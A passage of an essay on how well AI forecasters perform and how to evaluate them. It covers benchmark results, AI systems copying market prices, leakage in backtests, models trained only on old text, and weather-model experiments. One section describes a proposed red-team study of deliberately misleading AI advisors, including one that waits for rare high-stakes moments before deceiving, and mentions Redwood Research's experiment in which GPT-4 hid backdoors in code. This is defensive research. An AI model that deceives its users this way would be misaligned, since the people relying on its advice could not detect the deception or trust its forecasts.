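| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 69.8% |

The summer 2026 figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The Pros' remaining lead has a p-value of 0.935, so it could easily be luck.

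Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helps the bots, but not when the team is too large. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5, compared with about −2 for teams of two to ten. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

The forecast horizons are short here too. Typical spring questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All of them resolved by May.

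An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen. But a cup with about fifty questions involves a lot of luck. Partway through the summer, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

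### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected to the parity announcement within days. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024, "working largely alone" and with little updating.

The complaint about updating is fair, but saying the forecasters worked "largely alone" is an exaggeration. Karger and colleagues ran a nine-day exercise in which 39 superforecasters could, about halfway through, see and discuss each other's forecasts and reasoning. The baseline is also the median of about eight forecasts per question, which is usually more accurate than one person's forecast. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' paper made the opposite complaint, that comparing one AI model with a crowd is unfair to the model. This complaint matters less now because the leading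 systems also combine several forecasts.

The published scores are hard to interpret because the superforecaster baseline is old. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited the superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. These figures use the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. By August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell because the benchmark's pool of questions had become harder, while their forecasts and their score relative to the market hadn't changed.

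Metaculus's contests best address the complaint that the baseline is old, because both sides forecast the same events in the same season, and the result was again close to a tie. Good Judgment's article cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros led in every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that hasn't been true of the two 2026 contests. The old baseline is therefore probably not the main reason AI systems look as good as skilled humans on short-range questions.

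Good Judgment's complaint about the choice of questions matters more for strategy. The institute's examples of market questions include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which people can forecast largely from climate data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute but is right that decision-makers more often ask about new situations with little data.

### Copying the market price

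ForecastBench also gives entrants in its main ranking the market price for each market question from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Its forecast equaled the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price.

*The copier line* tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against market prices. It found that 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better, after allowing for the number of tests. The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is more accurate than the older price that entrants saw (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so some of the 442 may have matched the price they were shown. However, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than someone would have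 by submitting the older price unchanged.

| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The superforecasters and Cassi's system each beat the market by a margin that would be statistically significant if only one entry had been tested. But among 527 entries, luck alone could produce about two such results. According to the analysis, both still deserve separate consideration because other people had already singled them out. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but is much weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already scored well on many of the same questions.

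When an advisor uses a market price, its score gives it credit for what the traders know. There is nothing wrong with using the price, and a leader who wants the best probability should want the advisor to do so. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes an explicit check in Cassi's method. If the system's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01.

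Two other tests suggest that AI systems add little to the market. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the models added close to zero information, and that bigger models added no more. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though only one round of their forecasts was available. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system only equalled the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. It also says that superforecasters were at 100% before the September 2025 rate cut, when the market was in the low 90s. Moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006, so that meeting alone is weak evidence that superforecasters outperform the market.

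### Questions that have no market

An AI advisor whose good record depends on prediction market prices may be much less accurate on questions that have no market. For example, nobody runs a market on what a sanctioned ruler's successor will do about missiles in year eight.

For example, suppose an advisor answers 100 questions. On 90 of them it copies the market price and scores 0.08. On the other ten it knows nothing, so it answers 50% and scores 0.25. Its average is 0.097, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.096 in ForecastBench's first round. The advisor would look like an excellent forecaster to the leader, even though it knows nothing about the questions for which the leader can't look up a market price.

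Without market prices, ForecastBench's own models scored only 51.5 on an index where always saying 50% scores 50. They had no search tools, so the best current systems should do much better. Metaculus's bots nearly tied with the Pros without seeing the Pros' forecasts, although they could search the web and may have found prices on other sites. On data-series questions, which have no market, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the institute's preliminary July results. But those questions have long histories of similar events, while a question about the succession in one country has neither a market nor a long history.

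A leader can check whether an advisor is copying market forecasts by scoring questions that have a market separately from those that don't. Where a market exists, it is useful to compare the advisor's score with the market's on the questions where they disagreed, since copied answers are no evidence of the advisor's own skill.

Choosing a strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which neither programme's headline results test. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is building a new test. For causal questions, it is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one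 decision and see what happens. They can therefore see the result of a rejected option, which a real leader never can, but only for decisions within the game.

### Alexander's two questions

Companies already sell AI forecasts about events well beyond any tested horizon. In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried two of these services. He asked how likely colds in the United States were to halve by 2040, because philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she interpreted the question.

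Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch put the probability at 1% and Preseen put it at 2.2%. Alexander's movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably not one that AI forecasters are good at, and didn't give up hope. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since he had rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

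His reason is good but limited. Neither service had a public record on unprecedented treaties, and Todd found that human superforecasters, the usual standard for these systems, have underestimated AI progress more than AI experts have. AI forecasters have underestimated it too. In the summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, and it has since done so.

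But the same reason counts against the answer about colds, because that forecast looked 14 years ahead and no AI forecaster has a scored public record at anything like that horizon. Alexander could fairly argue that vaccine development has a long history to learn from, while a treaty of this kind has few precedents, and this difference would justify trusting the 7% somewhat more. The argument would be more convincing if he had made it before seeing the answers. His reason looks sound, but he applied it selectively, which is a form of evasion even if he was right to doubt the other forecast.

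A lack of testing is also a reason to give a forecast less weight, but not to ignore it. It doesn't show whether 1% is too low or too high. Suppose someone had put the treaty's chances at 20% and now gives the AI forecasters half the weight, taking their answer as 1.6%. A simple average gives about 11% and averaging the log odds gives 6%, both well below 20%. Even if the chances are low, the campaign may still be worth funding, because a small chance of preventing a disaster can be worth a lot of money. The funding decision depends on how much the campaign raises the treaty's chances, which is a conditional question.

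A leader can avoid Alexander's position by deciding in advance how much to trust an advisor on each subject and horizon. Interim forecasts would also help with the treaty. Both services could estimate the chance that the two governments will open formal talks on verifying AI limits within a year, or agree to a joint trial of the technology within two. If events like these kept happening after the services had rated them very unlikely, that would be a better reason to doubt the 1%.

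### When similar models agree

The two services' similar answers about colds, which encouraged Alexander, are weaker evidence than they seem. Most AI forecasters are versions of a few companies' models with added research tools, so they are likely to share mistakes, as copies of one model would. In Metaculus's spring survey of outside bot makers, the ten highest-scoring respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

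The gap between two forecasts depends only on the errors they don't share. If both services overlooked the same promising vaccine, their answers would both be too low but still close together. Averaging two forecasts with equally large errors reduces the typical error by about 29% if the errors are independent, but by less than 3% if their correlation is 0.9.

Forecasters also look closer together than they are when probabilities are low. The two treaty forecasts, 1% and 2.2%, differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but someone deciding how much to spend on the treaty would value the chance of success more than twice as highly at 2.2% as at 1%.

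The services don't always agree. Bright Line Watch, a group that tracks the state of American democracy, collected forecasts from FutureSearch, Preseen and a third company, Mantic, on possible events in 2027 and 2028 for *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Preseen gave a 27% chance that two or more American judges or legislators would be victims of murder or attempted murder, while Mantic gave 50% and FutureSearch 87%. At least two of those forecasts must be far off, so strong disagreement is a useful warning.

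A leader can check how reliable agreement between two advisors is by looking at resolved questions where both gave an event less than a 10% chance. If 20% of those events happened, the leader should treat the next such pair of forecasts as closer to 20%, at least on similar subjects and time horizons.

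## Experiments that withhold data from a model

ForecastBench's first ten-year questions will have answers in 2034, but researchers could immediately score ten-year forecasts from a model trained only on text written before 1990. This kind of test, in which a model forecasts past events that it isn't supposed to know about, is called a backtest. By running backtests with many models and starting dates, researchers could directly estimate *r*, the correlation between short-range and long-range skill.

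In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes a simple version, which is to ask a model trained in 2021 what happened in 2022 and 2023. A much harder version would test whether a model given all the data available in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. Shulman would use such questions to check rules of reasoning that had already worked on easier problems. He wants the rules to be few and simple, because a large enough set could list the answers.

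### Only one history

Shulman is more cautious about using the past to train forecasters. "We have only one history", he says, so learning the answer to one question helps a model answer others. If a model's knowledge stops in 2002 and developers train it on whether there was a recession in 2008, its forecasts of unemployment and health in those years will also shift, so they no longer test its foresight. Similarly, correcting a model on quantum mechanics gives it a hint about nuclear weapons.

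Questions about individuals are less of a problem because what happens to one worker next year is largely independent of what happens to another, so a million workers can supply a lot of training data. But there is only one world economy, and Shulman says that learning macroeconomics properly would take something like billions of planets. Even for testing, the years from 1931 to 2025 contain only nine separate ten-year periods.

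Training on events in date order keeps a model from seeing a later event before an earlier one. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this only teaches short-range forecasting. By the time the model forecasts an event in 2008, it has already learned what happened in 2007.

### Finnveden's scheme

In the Forethought essay discussed earlier, Lukas Finnveden proposes a way to make progress even with so little long-range data.

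The first step is to train a model on questions about tomorrow's news. Some AI systems write the questions, others forecast the answers, and others read the next day's paper and resolve the questions. There is so much data that a model can learn habits nobody can put into words, and if a habit stops working, the model's scores will soon drop.

The second step uses questions that resolve in one to twelve months. Researchers tell different systems to use different strategies, check that each system follows its strategy, and compare the scores. They need this check because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its forecast. Developers then use good examples or further training to teach models the strategies that worked.

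Beyond a year, people have to judge the reasoning themselves, so they should rely only on lessons from the second step that humans can understand. "Arguments from analogy tend to work poorly" would qualify, because a person can at least ask whether analogies that fail at nine months would also fail at nine years. A 100,000-word prompt that improves scores for unknown reasons would not qualify. Finnveden would like to test such lessons on a competent model trained without any data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years.

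The proposed experiments would also test what happens when an advisor tries to deceive. In one set of studies, researchers would make medium-range advice as accurate as possible. In another, a red team, playing the attacker, would make the AI advisors as subtly misleading as it could. Researchers would then see whether people using the advice notice the deception or end up with terrible forecasts.

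If the users end up with terrible forecasts, Finnveden says we should assume that an AI system with hidden aims could mislead us about medium-range and long-range questions. It could probably also mislead us about short-range questions in situations it recognises as rare and high-stakes, since an advisor might wait for such a situation before deceiving anyone. The result would show that users couldn't detect a dishonest advisor, not that any particular advisor is dishonest. If users did notice the deception, that would be reassuring only about deception no better than the red team's.

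Researchers can't run this trial on past events, because the human participants already know what happened. Questions with a twelve-month horizon therefore take twelve months to resolve, which is one reason Finnveden wants work on such experiments to start early.

Parts of the scheme already exist. AI systems can write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk, as with the set of 1,499 described earlier. Researchers have also built models whose training data stops at a fixed date, though mostly small ones. Shulman mentions a related experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in code. The researchers tested ways to get working code without letting a backdoor through, and had partial success. Misleading strategic advice is probably harder to catch, since nobody can test it by running it.

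### How the future leaks into a backtest

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, which can happen even if the model has read nothing about the event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 can include the question only because the answer is already known to be no. A model that can infer when the test is taking place can therefore answer 0% without any information about her health. If a fair forecast in 2021 was 40%, it gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the model that used the test date gets a perfect score of 0.

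A question's inclusion in a dataset can also reveal its answer. One published dataset of resolved questions asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Because the question had resolved years before 2036, the answer had to be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset consisted of questions that had resolved early, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to answer for a similar reason.

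Tests of long-term strategies are especially prone to the bias that comes from scoring only the questions that have already been settled. Suppose a test uses 100 questions from 2016 about whether various events would happen before 2036, and 15 of the events have happened by 2026. Only those 15 questions can be scored, and a forecaster who says 100% every time gets them all right. The remedy is to use only questions where the answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be, which here means waiting until 2036.

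Search tools cause another kind of leakage. Web pages can be edited while keeping their original dates, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021. A leader backtesting a forecast about a coup would have the same problem if the search engine ranked pages about an obscure colonel highly because he later seized power.

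A developer's stated cutoff date doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing about later events, and telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They concede that it might have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

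Memory is also a problem for training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model can answer questions about remembered events without searching or reasoning, so rewarding it for those answers improves neither skill. The paper suggests training on events that models don't remember well.

How much a model remembers is hard to measure. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth. They measured how often a model ranked a strong period above a weak one, which would be 50% for random guessing. Models that could not have memorized the answers still scored up to 64%, because dates and eras carry some information about growth. To detect memory, the paper recommends comparing a model with these memory-free models on the same questions, and most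 modern models scored higher than they did.

Leakage doesn't always raise scores, though. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared market return forecasts from models trained on data up to the forecast date with those from later versions. In 56 of 65 combinations of model and international market, an investor would have done worse using the later version. Each version was trained separately, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the extra data. Still, subtracting a fixed amount from a leaky backtest's score can't correct it.

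### Why a clean backtest can still mislead

Even with no leakage, the top-ranked model may not be the best forecaster. Paleka and colleagues describe a backtest from 2024 in which many questions about 2025 depend on who wins the American presidential election. Suppose the election is a coin toss, and each event has an 80% chance if one party wins and 20% if the other does. A model that accounts for both outcomes forecasts 50% for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A model that assumes the first party will win forecasts 80%, and its expected score is 0.16 if that party wins and 0.52 if it loses. Its average of 0.34 is worse, but half the time it ranks above the first model on nearly every leaderboard.

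Paleka and colleagues recommend running several backtests with different starting dates, so that no single election determines all the results. This becomes difficult over long horizons because, for example, almost any forecast made in 1930 about the 1940s depends on whether there will be another world war.

Writing questions from old news articles is easy, but the articles mostly report things that happened, and details in the questions can give the answer away. One set asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that set were questions nobody would have asked beforehand. A good score on such questions is a poor guide to how an advisor would do on questions a leader chose in advance.

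### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to keep a model from knowing about later events is to train it from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists several other families of such models. TiMaGPT has twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, ChronoGPT has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Ten-year forecasts from the ChronoGPT models with cutoffs up to 2015 could already be scored.

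He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built date-limited models that can follow instructions. They describe these models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound because it reflects only what a model can predict without leaked training data. A stronger model with the same cutoff might do better.

The largest of the historical models is probably talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and was trained on English text published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) measured the probability the model assigned to the wording of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) found a similar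 fall after the cutoff for TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. For a modern model, the probability stayed comparatively flat.

These results show that the cutoffs mostly work, but the results don't yet measure long-range forecasting. A model with a 1930 cutoff would assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch partly because the vocabulary is new, even if it rated space travel as likely. A better test of foresight would pair each event with a similarly worded one that didn't happen, or score the model's probabilities on resolvable questions against a baseline. Levine and colleagues plan to develop better measures of how forecasting declines at longer horizons.

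The long-range answers from talkie so far are entertaining but hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers cast doubt on a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. But Levine and colleagues found that the model had picked up some details of that war, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because later text got past their filters.

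The starting date of talkie's forecasts is unclear. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that it sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, whom it expects Abraham Lincoln to succeed. A forecast for 1950 could therefore have a horizon of 20 years or 90.

Digitized copies of old books can also contain modern text. Luo and colleagues had to remove ownership stamps and catalogue numbers added by modern libraries, as well as web addresses introduced when the text was processed. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can introduce modern ideas too. Talkie's developers used a Claude model to judge its answers, while Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely to words from the old source text.

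A bigger problem for forecasting is that these models aren't very capable. On a test of easy science questions, talkie got 56% right and TypewriterLM 43%, compared with 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Some of the gap comes from questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and some from badly scanned text. If talkie's forecasts of the 1950s are wrong, we can't tell whether the decade was unpredictable or the model is too weak. More computing power would help, but a strong model with a much earlier cutoff would probably need synthetic text. Finnveden warns that the modern models writing that text could leak modern knowledge into it.

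### Removing the strongest storms

Weather researchers can run a cleaner experiment because they have decades of consistent data and can remove one kind of event from it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on weak tropical cyclones but not strong ones could forecast the strongest. They trained FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on weather data from 1979 to 2015.

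The researchers trained 25 models, five on each of five versions of the training data. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the scale.

| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good |
| The quarter containing Category 3–5 cyclones anywhere | Far too weak |
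| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Some skill there, much better than with none anywhere |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill there, much better than with none anywhere |

The random removal serves as a control, showing that the models in the third row failed because they hadn't seen strong cyclones, not because they had less data.

One example of this failure is Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong cyclones went below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Models trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals. They predicted a Category 3 storm, and nothing in their forecasts indicated an error.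 Even when Sun and colleagues started the forecast with a storm stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken.

The models could still forecast where the storms would go, which depends mostly on ordinary large-scale winds. Training on strong cyclones in one ocean also helped with forecasts in another. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific storms, models trained without any strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on all the data. But training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, because different physical processes drive them.

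By analogy, cases from other countries would help the sanctions advisor if the same mechanism is at work, but might not if they only look similar. A currency collapse after a lost war might teach it little about one caused by sanctions. The analogy may not hold, however, because FourCastNet learns from numbers about the atmosphere, while a language model can also learn from theories and arguments about events that have never happened. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by training two small language models, one without any text about successful sanctions, and comparing their forecasts of such cases.

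A good forecast doesn't prove that a model has learned the mechanism. Even the FourCastNet models trained on the full dataset predicted winds and pressures near the centre of the storms that violated the physical balance that nearly holds in real cyclones.

### What newer weather models can do

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the 2024 storm that flooded Dubai. The storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted over 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that region was 33. The models seem to have learned from similar storms elsewhere, and the researchers found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones.

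Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared leading AI models with a conventional model based on the equations of the atmosphere. Most of the AI models were more accurate on average, but the conventional model was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors were larger when an event broke the record by a wider margin. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

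The newest models have improved a lot at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's FGN forecast storm position better than the leading conventional system for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also predicts strength and size well, with an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. Its training data included a global database of past cyclones, so its results show how much relevant examples help, but not how well the model would perform without them.

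### Why average scores hide rare failures

The FourCastNet models that missed every Category 5 storm had about the same global accuracy as the others. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation. If a model's errors were equal everywhere and then doubled only at those points, its average error would rise by about 0.5%.

Averages can hide the same failure in an advisor's record. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets about 0.10 overall. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher,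 although a leader worried about war or a financial collapse would much rather have the first.

Scoring the rare events separately would reveal the difference, but it takes many questions. Of fifty independent events that each have a 5% chance of happening, two or three will happen on average, and there is about an 8% chance that none will.
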